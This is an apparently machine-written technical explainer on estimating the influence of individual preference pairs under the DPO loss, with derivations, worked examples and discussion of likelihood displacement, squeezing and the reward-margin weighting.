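# Estimating the influence of individual preference pairs under the direct preference optimization loss

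## What direct preference optimization minimises and what an influence estimate predicts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a human or machine annotator preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to replace a longer pipeline, in which developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert dates DPO's spread to autumn 2023, when open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out.

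A preference dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and a model trained on it may behave in ways its developers never intended. Influence estimation is one way to look for the comparisons that contributed to a given behaviour. An influence estimate predicts, without retraining, how a measured property of the model would differ if one comparison had been left out of the training data.

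### A preference pair and its loss

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied the DPO data behind OLMo 2, an open family of language models, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). One prompt in the data requests a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the preferred answer is the poem, while the other answer is a refusal. Another prompt requests a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, and the preferred answer is a refusal. The dataset holds about 378,000 pairs, so nobody can tell by reading them how much the poem pair contributed to the finished model's tendency to write insults.

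Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer (the chosen completion) and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one (the rejected completion). DPO rests on an assumption about how the labels arise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, every completion has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

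Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

The older pipeline learned $r$ with a second network. Rafailov and colleagues avoid that by looking at the pipeline's final stage, which maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over completions has moved from that of a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This problem has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

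$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible completion, which is too expensive to compute. But the two completions in a pair share a prompt, so the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels when one subtracts them. What remains for each completion is its implicit reward, $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\theta$ its parameters. The reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one:

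$$m = \beta \Big( \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big] \Big).$$

The Bradley–Terry probability of the observed label is then $\sigma(m)$. The pair's loss is $\ell = -\log \sigma(m)$, and DPO minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Training usually starts from the reference model, so every margin begins at 0 and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, if training raises the log-probability of the mocking poem by 5 and lowers that of the refusal by 15, the margin is $0.1 \times (5 + 15) = 2$ and the loss falls to 0.13. If both shifts were reversed, the margin would be −2 and the loss 2.13. The margin would also be 2 if the log-probability of the poem *fell* by 10 and that of the refusal fell by 30. Lambert warns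 about this possibility, which arises because the loss depends on the gap and not on where either probability ends up.

The margin is the relative shift in log-probability multiplied by the parameter $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 requires a relative shift of 20, while at 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, it requires a shift of 4. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model near the reference, and a small one lets it move further away. Shifts are measured from the reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, just before DPO. Where no such checkpoint is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fitting a model to the chosen completions alone. The reference model's probabilities are constant during training. The loss has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference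 Optimization* (2025) points out, the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. Apart from any weight decay a developer adds, the objective is simply an average over pairs.

### The effect of leaving one pair out

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters after training on all $N$ pairs and $\hat\theta_{-i}$ the parameters after training without pair $i$. Let $f(\theta)$ be the measurement, the number whose change is to be explained. It could be the loss on held-out pairs, the reward margin of a particular pair, or the log-probability of a particular response to a particular prompt. Any smooth function of the parameters will do. The leave-one-out effect of pair $i$ is

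$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

Computing a pair's influence directly requires a new training run for each pair, or about 378,000 runs for the OLMo 2 data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from robust statistics into modern machine learning as a way to estimate this influence without retraining. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) proposes a correction to the influence function but describes it as by far the most widely used and studied method of data attribution.

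The trick is to treat removal as one point on a continuous scale. Write the training objective as $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ell_j(\theta)$ and give pair $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell_i(\theta).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. At $\epsilon = -1/N$ the extra term exactly cancels the pair's own share of the average, and what is left has the same minimum as training on the other $N-1$ pairs. For every $\epsilon$ in between, the gradient of the objective vanishes at the minimum:

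$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiate this condition with respect to $\epsilon$, remembering that $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ itself depends on $\epsilon$:

$$\big[\nabla^2 L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla^2 \ell_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon)\big] \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Now set $\epsilon = 0$ and write $H = \nabla^2 L(\hat\theta)$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. The second term in the bracket disappears, and

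$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This is the rate at which the parameters move as the pair gains weight. (Koh and Liang reach it through a Taylor expansion, which comes to the same thing.) Removal is a step of $-1/N$, so the two minus signs cancel and the parameters move by about $\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$. The chain rule then gives the change in the measurement:

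$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The right-hand side is the influence score of pair $i$. The pair's loss gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is the only factor specific to the pair, and how the two completions contribute to it needs separate treatment. The measurement gradient $\nabla f$ shows which parameter changes affect the behaviour under study. Koh and Liang describe $H$ as the "resistance" of the other training points. If removing a pair shifts the parameters in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the rest of the data, the other points offer little resistance and the shift is large.

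### Signs

Throughout, a positive score means that removing the pair would *raise* the measurement. If the measurement is held-out loss, a pair with a positive score is helpful, since the loss would be higher without it. If the measurement is the log-probability of an unwanted response, the pairs that make that response more likely have negative scores, since removing them would lower its log-probability. The poem pair would presumably have a negative score if the measurement were the log-probability of a different insult.

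Papers define influence with different signs, and mixing their conventions can easily lead to deleting the wrong examples. *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, uses the same order as here, performance without the example minus performance with it. Koh and Liang instead report the derivative for *adding* weight, which has a minus sign in front and no factor of $1/N$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) follows their convention, so a positive score on a test loss marks a harmful example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the sign for removal and notes the change in a footnote. For DPO, *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the leave-one-out effect as performance with the pair minus performance without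 it.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

The following derivation is illustrative and does not come from a paper. It uses one prompt with two completions, A and B, and a model whose single parameter $\theta$ is the reward margin of A over B. A hundred annotators each compare the two completions; 75 choose A and 25 choose B. This gives a hundred pairs, with margin $\theta$ where A won and $-\theta$ where B won. The average loss is lowest where $\sigma(\theta) = 0.75$, so $\hat\theta = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$, and the Hessian there is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The measurement is $\theta$ itself.

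A pair in which B won has a loss gradient of 0.75, so removing it is predicted to change $\theta$ by $\frac{1}{100} \times 0.75 / 0.1875 = 0.0400$. Retraining on the remaining 99 pairs gives $\theta = \ln(75/24)$, a true change of 0.0408. A pair in which A won has a gradient of −0.25, a predicted effect of −0.0133 and a true effect of −0.0134. Both estimates are within about 2% of the true change, and a pair that goes against the majority has three times as much influence as one that agrees with it.

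### What the estimate assumes

The derivation leans on three assumptions:

1. Training has reached a minimum, so that $\nabla L(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. The Hessian at that minimum has an inverse. In the standard statement it is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction.
3. The change in weight is small enough for the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ to predict what happens at $\epsilon = -1/N$.

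Without a minimum, the stationarity condition is false at the point where the derivation evaluates it. If the Hessian has no inverse, the parameters can move in some direction without changing the gradient, and the equation for $d\hat\theta_\epsilon/d\epsilon$ has either no solution or infinitely many. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) impose both conditions in *Selective Tie Learning*, where they apply the classical formula to DPO to estimate the effect of *adding* pairs of equally good answers. The sign is therefore the reverse of the one for removal. They acknowledge that a real final checkpoint satisfies the gradient condition only approximately, and Sindlinger and colleagues write that neural networks usually violate the assumptions. How much this matters for DPO is a large, separate question.

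Of the three assumptions, smallness is the easiest to accept for a single pair in a large dataset, because one pair in 378,000 carries very little weight. It is harder to accept for groups. To first order, the scores of several pairs add up, so an analyst can rank pairs individually and then remove the top of the list together. Xiao and Aranguri removed as many as 30,000 pairs at once, about 8% of the data. In the hand-worked example, removing all twenty-five pairs in which B won has a predicted effect of $25 \times 0.04 = 1$. The true effect is infinite, because with unanimous annotators the loss keeps falling as $\theta$ grows and has no minimum.

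### Why the unit is the pair

The DPO objective is a sum with one term per preference pair. Removing a term leaves the DPO objective for the dataset without that pair, so leaving out a pair has a clear meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore score each triple of prompt, chosen completion and rejected completion as one data point.

A single completion has no term of its own in the loss. Removing the refusal from the poem pair leaves the pair's term, $-\log\sigma(m)$, undefined, because the margin $m$ is the difference between the two completions' implicit rewards. One can instead delete the whole pair or replace the refusal with another completion, but neither is the same as removing the refusal alone, and each has its own predicted effect.

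The distinction matters in practice because the same completion often appears in several pairs. For their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and formed all six possible pairs from each set of four. Each completion is therefore in three pairs, so removing it means removing all three, and the first-order prediction of the effect is the sum of their scores.

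For replacement, Koh and Liang move weight gradually from the old example to the new one. If $\ell_i$ is the loss of the original pair and $\ell_i'$ that of the altered pair, the same steps as before give

$$f(\hat\theta_{\text{new}}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \big(\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta) - \nabla \ell_i'(\hat\theta)\big).$$

Koh and Liang print the corresponding approximation for the parameters with the opposite sign, which contradicts their own definition. The new completion need not resemble the old one, because the gradual change is in the weight, not the text. The formula also covers swapping the labels, which makes the chosen completion the rejected one and changes the sign of the margin. In the example with a hundred annotators, changing one vote from B to A has a predicted effect of 0.0533 on $\theta$ and a true effect of 0.0541,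 a third more than deleting the vote.

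## How one pair's gradient divides between the chosen and the rejected completion

A preference pair enters its own influence score mainly through the gradient of its loss, $\nabla\ell$. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ depends on the parameters only through the reward margin $m$, so the chain rule needs two factors. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The derivative of $m$ with respect to the parameters is the margin gradient $J = \beta(g_w - g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants and drop out. The product is

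$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w - g_l),$$

a formula that Rafailov and colleagues give in their original paper. The reference model now matters only through the sigmoid weight $\sigma(-m)$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the margin grows.

Both completions carry the same factor, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, with opposite signs. Putting the gradient into the influence score for removing the pair splits the score in the same way:

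$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{N}\Big[\nabla f^\top H^{-1} g_w - \nabla f^\top H^{-1} g_l\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is the chosen completion's contribution and the second is the rejected completion's. (Neither term is the effect of deleting that completion alone, which the loss leaves undefined.)

The chosen and rejected completions can contribute unequally even though their gradients, $g_w$ and $g_l$, are multiplied by equal factors. The log-probability of a completion is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is also a sum, with more terms for a longer completion. The two gradients can also point in very different directions relative to $\nabla f$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that the rejected gradient often has the larger norm.

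### Log-probabilities and probabilities

Several papers nevertheless claim that the DPO loss itself favours the rejected side. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, conclude from the derivatives of the loss that DPO lowers the probability of rejected completions faster than it raises that of chosen ones. With $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ for the two probabilities under the model in training, the derivatives are

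$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\beta\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{\beta\sigma(-m)}{\pi_l}.$$

The derivative for the rejected completion is larger in magnitude than the one for the chosen completion, by a factor of $\pi_w/\pi_l$. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pair with $\pi_w = 0.10$ and $\pi_l = 0.02$, which makes the factor five. If the reference model gives both completions equal probability and $\beta = 0.1$, the derivatives are 2.30 for the rejected completion and −0.46 for the chosen one. *3D-Properties* (2024), *SGDPO* (2025) and *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), contain the same ratio.

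The algebra is correct. But the conclusion would follow only if training adjusted the two probabilities directly, as free variables. Training adjusts $\theta$, and the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla\pi_w = \pi_w g_w$. The chosen side's part of the parameter gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \pi_w}\nabla\pi_w = -\frac{\beta\sigma(-m)}{\pi_w}\,\pi_w\, g_w = -\beta\sigma(-m)\,g_w,$$

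and the $\pi_w$ cancels. The same happens to $\pi_l$ on the other side. The factor of five never reaches the parameters, and so it never reaches an influence score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge as much when they note that DPO balances the two sides in log-probability.

If anything, the example suggests the opposite. If a step raises the chosen log-probability by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one by 0.1, $\pi_w$ rises from 0.10 to 0.1105 and $\pi_l$ falls from 0.02 to 0.0181, so the chosen probability changes by more than five times as much.

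Feng and colleagues use each completion's probability relative to the reference model instead of its raw probability, which makes the factor $e^{m/\beta}$. This factor is 1 at the start of training. At a margin of 2 with $\beta = 0.1$, it is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, but the two coefficients in the parameter gradient are still identical.

Ma and colleagues call the DPO loss "negatively imbalanced", meaning that the derivative for the rejected completion is larger in magnitude than the one for the chosen completion. With raw probabilities, this holds only when the model already finds the chosen completion more probable than the rejected one. A completion's probability is a product over its tokens, so a long answer usually has a far smaller probability than a short one. For the pair that prefers a mocking poem to a refusal, the poem would presumably have the larger derivative. They also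 contrast DPO with the reward-model stage of the older pipeline, whose loss they find balanced, but they differentiate that loss with respect to the reward and DPO's with respect to the probability. With respect to the implicit rewards, DPO's derivatives are $-\sigma(-m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$, which are just as balanced. In their simplified model, where the gradients of different responses' logits (the scores before normalisation) are at right angles, one DPO step raises the chosen logit by exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one.

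The chosen completion can add only a limited amount to the margin, because its log-probability cannot rise above 0. If its reference log-probability is −30, it can add at most 3 at $\beta = 0.1$. The rejected completion can add any amount, because its log-probability can fall without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, attribute DPO's failure to raise chosen probabilities to "the dominant influence of rejected responses on the loss function", and they propose a loss that bounds this influence. The lack of a lower limit on the rejected log-probability is a better reason for such a bound than the ratio of derivatives.

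Chen and colleagues tested a version of DPO in which the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions have different coefficients. Their loss multiplies the chosen side's coefficient by a capped, length-normalised version of the probability factor. Although this changes the coefficient of every pair, the results differed only slightly from plain DPO's. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with a baseline's, rose from 46.4% to 48.3%. The new loss did better than plain DPO in 13 of 16 hyperparameter settings. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, plain DPO scored slightly higher, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

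### Why better chosen completions help more

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that the quality of the chosen completions matters most. This sounds like the opposite conclusion, but they measured the benchmark scores of finished models, not the size of any gradient. For each prompt they collected five responses, used a reward model to grade them from worst to best, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations.

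With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst response always rejected, improving the chosen response from the low tier to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the best response was always chosen, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 regardless of which response was rejected. The first comparison also widens the quality gap within each pair, so it cannot show whether the gain came from better chosen responses or from the wider gap. In a further experiment that separated the two, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points at a similar gap, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points with identical chosen responses.

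This is consistent with equal coefficients, because replacing a poor chosen response with a good one changes the direction of $g_w$, and scores on a benchmark for good answers are sensitive to that direction.

Pan and colleagues also describe a setting in which the rejected side averages out. Suppose the rejected completions come from the model in training itself. For any model, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over its own samples is zero, because

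$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid weight is close to ½ for every pair, so the rejected terms nearly cancel across the dataset. The remaining gradient is roughly $\beta/2$ times that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen completions, plus a weak pull towards the reference model. In one test, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. The rejected terms cancel only when averaged over many pairs, so each pair's influence score still includes its own $g_l$.

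### The influence of one pair on another

Often the behaviour under study is itself a comparison: does the model prefer the right answer on some other prompt? Take the measurement to be the reward margin of a query pair, with gradients $g'_w$ and $g'_l$ for its two completions. Then $\nabla f = \beta(g'_w - g'_l)$. Writing $\langle a, b\rangle$ for $a^\top H^{-1} b$, the influence score of the training pair expands to

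$$-\frac{\beta^2\sigma(-m)}{N}\Big[\langle g'_w, g_w\rangle - \langle g'_w, g_l\rangle - \langle g'_l, g_w\rangle + \langle g'_l, g_l\rangle\Big].$$

This expansion is a direct substitution. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a similar expression for a single training step, in which the change in another response's log-probability is a chosen term minus a rejected term. Subtracting one query completion's change from the other's gives four terms.

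| Training completion | Query completion | Sign in the bracket | Effect of training on the pair when the inner product is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Chosen | + | Raises the query's chosen completion |
| Rejected | Chosen | − | Lowers the query's chosen completion |
| Chosen | Rejected | − | Raises the query's rejected completion |
| Rejected | Rejected | + | Lowers the query's rejected completion |

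In the earlier example, the mocking poem is chosen and a refusal is rejected. Suppose the query is the pair about a children's television show, in which the refusal is chosen and the sarcastic critique is rejected. The two refusals probably have similar gradients, as do the poem and the critique. Both similarities enter with a minus sign, so the bracket is negative and the score is positive, which means that removing the poem pair should raise the query's margin. If the measurement is the query's loss instead of its margin, the score is multiplied by $-\sigma(-m_q)$, where $m_q$ is the query's margin.

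### What cancels when completions share text

The chosen and rejected completions often begin with the same tokens. The model predicts each of these tokens from the same context in both completions, so they contribute identical terms to $g_w$ and $g_l$. These terms cancel exactly in $g_w - g_l$, regardless of the curvature or the measurement.

The gradients from shared text after the first difference cancel only partly, because the contexts are no longer the same. Yuan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product. The cosine similarity was much higher for matching words, and close to 1 for some.

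The four inner products can therefore be large while their signed sum is small. For example, let the query be the training pair itself and let $H$ be the identity. Suppose the shared part of the gradients has squared length 100, and the distinguishing parts are equal and opposite, at right angles to the shared part, each with squared length 1. The four inner products are then 101, 99, 99 and 101, and the bracket is $101 - 99 - 99 + 101 = 4$. A 1% error in one of them would change the result by about a quarter. Subtracting the gradients before taking the inner product avoids this problem.

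If a query's two completions share an opening, the gradient of that opening cancels only when the measurement $f$ is a margin between the two completions. If $f$ is the log-probability of one completion, the opening's gradient remains in $\nabla f$.

### Why a rising margin need not raise the chosen completion

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, with $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$. To first order, the log-probabilities change by

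$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_l \approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

A small gradient step on a pair widens its margin, the chosen log-probability minus the rejected one, by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities and $C$ is a positive scalar. The change in each log-probability also depends on the other completion's gradient through $g_w\cdot g_l$, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The chosen log-probability rises only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is less than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected one falls only if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is less than $\|g_l\|^2$.

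If $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, then $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 5$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 2$. Up to the positive factor $C$, the chosen log-probability changes by $1 - 2 = -1$ and the rejected one by $2 - 5 = -3$. The gap between them grows by 2, even though the training step makes the chosen completion less likely.

For an influence score, the choice of measurement now decides the sign. With $H$ equal to the identity, removing this pair would lower its margin and *raise* the log-probability of its chosen completion. Curvature can alter the result as well. If

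$$H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

the effects of adding weight to the pair are +0.5 on the chosen log-probability and −1.5 on the rejected one. The gap still grows by 2, but now the chosen completion gains.

The difference between probabilities and log-probabilities also explains an odd claim in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), that for similar completions the chosen probability can fall by more than the rejected one. A small step on the pair can have this effect on the probabilities, but not on the log-probabilities. For example, if the chosen and rejected probabilities start at 0.10 and 0.02, log-probability changes of −0.1 and −0.3 reduce them by 0.0095 and 0.0052.

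Yuan and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected completions fell when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on a summarisation dataset. In their GPT-2 experiments, the chosen log-probability rose only when the answers were single words. It fell when a shared ending followed the differing word, and fell further when the ending was longer. Their explanation assumes that the model predicts the shared ending slightly better after the chosen word. If a token in the ending has probability 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected word, the chosen completion pushes the token's logit up by 0.1 and the rejected completion pushes it down by 0.2, because the gradient is larger where the token's probability is lower. The net push is downward if both contexts share that logit.

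### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "likelihood displacement" to mean that the average log-probability of the chosen completions falls along with the preference loss. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment trains a model on one prompt with two single-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" became more likely. Some large drops were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the probability moved to other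 spellings of "yes".

These results seem to contradict a theorem of Yuan and colleagues that a chosen single-token answer gains probability. Their proof holds fixed the hidden state, the vector from which the last layer computes its predictions, while Razin and colleagues let it change. Each token $z$ has an output vector $W_z$, and its logit is the inner product of $W_z$ with the hidden state. Training on a pair with chosen token $w$ and rejected token $l$ moves the hidden state along $W_w - W_l$, and the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes by $W_z\cdot(W_w - W_l)$ plus an amount common to all tokens. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remainder may align better with "Yes" than with "No".

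The same experiments show the limits of a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which states that training doesn't change the probability of a response outside the data. The theorem cannot hold in general for a network that uses the same parameters for every response.

For longer completions, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of each completion. Then

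$$\text{CHES} = s_w\cdot s_l - \|s_w\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed hidden states in place of gradients, and a high score predicts that the chosen completion's log-probability will fall. Computing it takes only a forward pass over the data. In experiments that trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking, the order of the scores matched the order of the drops in chosen log-probability. Edit distance, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the drops.

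One safety experiment used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and refusals were ranked above compliance. Since the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also prevented it, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

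Training on a pair in which both completions are refusals can thus make refusals rarer. An influence score can detect this if it is computed for the log-probability of a harmful response, but not if it is computed for the margin between two refusals.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland find that when training pushes down an unlikely completion, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever was already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect. It happens because a gradient step on the logits that lowers $\log\pi_l$ reduces the rejected token's logit by $c(1-\pi_l)$ and raises every other logit by $c$ times that token's own probability, so the most likely token gets the largest increase.

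If four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, a step with $c = 1$ against the last token changes them to 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The second and third tokens lose almost half their probability, although the step targets only the last token.

In a DPO pair, the chosen side contributes the same spread-out term as the rejected side, with the opposite sign. At the first token where the completions differ, the context is identical, so the two terms cancel and the gradient directly pushes only those two tokens' logits. Squeezing therefore has to come from later positions, where the contexts differ, so it cannot explain the initial displacement in the single-word experiments. Some later papers nevertheless treat "squeezing" and "displacement" as synonyms.

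To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both completions. Nearly all of them fell during DPO. The exception was the sequence of the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. They reduced the effect by first fine-tuning on both completions, which raised the rejected one's probability before DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons when ChatGPT was the judge and in 60% when Claude was.

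### Later work on the rejected gradient

Later work mostly agrees that the rejected side causes the trouble, but differs on the conditions. *Stable Preference Optimization* reports that the chosen log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one falls throughout. A single measurement late in training would miss the early rise. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected completions that the model already separates well. Their loss is small, but the rejected part of the gradient can remain disproportionately large and noisy. The paper attributes the problem to leaving that part unregulated, not to preference training itself. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise attributes squeezing to improperly applied gradient ascent, and extends the analysis to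 GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also uses negative gradients.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) connects the effect to curvature. It finds that updates against rejected answers make prediction errors grow quickly along the directions in which the loss curves most, and it proposes an optimiser that counteracts this growth. An influence score multiplies the pair's gradient by $H^{-1}$, which shrinks the gradient's components along these directions. A pair whose rejected completion contributes mainly along them could therefore matter a good deal during training and still receive a small score at the end.

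## How the reward margin scales a pair's influence

A pair can also end with a small score because the model has learned it. In the loss gradient $-\sigma(-m)J$, the sigmoid weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales the margin gradient $J$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this weight is the probability the model assigns to the *opposite* label, so the pair's gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the annotator's label. For large margins, the weight is roughly $e^{-m}$, so each additional unit of margin divides it by about 2.7.

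| Reward margin $m$ | Sigmoid weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Log-ratio gap at $\beta = 0.1$ | Log-ratio gap at $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | −40 | −8 |
| −2 | 0.881 | −20 | −4 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 30 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 40 | 8 |

The log-ratio gap $m/\beta$ is the shift in the chosen completion's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, in nats (natural-log units). A gap of 40 nats multiplies the odds between the two completions by about $2 \times 10^{17}$, but if each completion has 200 tokens, this requires log-probability to rise by an average of only 0.1 nats per chosen token and fall by an average of 0.1 nats per rejected token.

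The weight can fall towards zero when the reward margin is positive, but when the margin is negative it can at most double, from 0.5 to 1. It depends on how the model ranks the completions, not on how much better the chosen one really is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example for a similar loss without a reference model. In one pair, the better solution leads by 10 units of true reward, but the model is nearly indifferent, and the weight is 0.50. In another, the true difference is only 0.01, but the model strongly prefers the worse solution, and the weight is 0.92. The trivial comparison gets the larger weight, though by less than a factor of two.

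Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weight the language model can degenerate. With a constant weight, the loss would be linear in the margin, so training would keep widening every pair's margin at full strength, however large it already was.

### The two roles of beta

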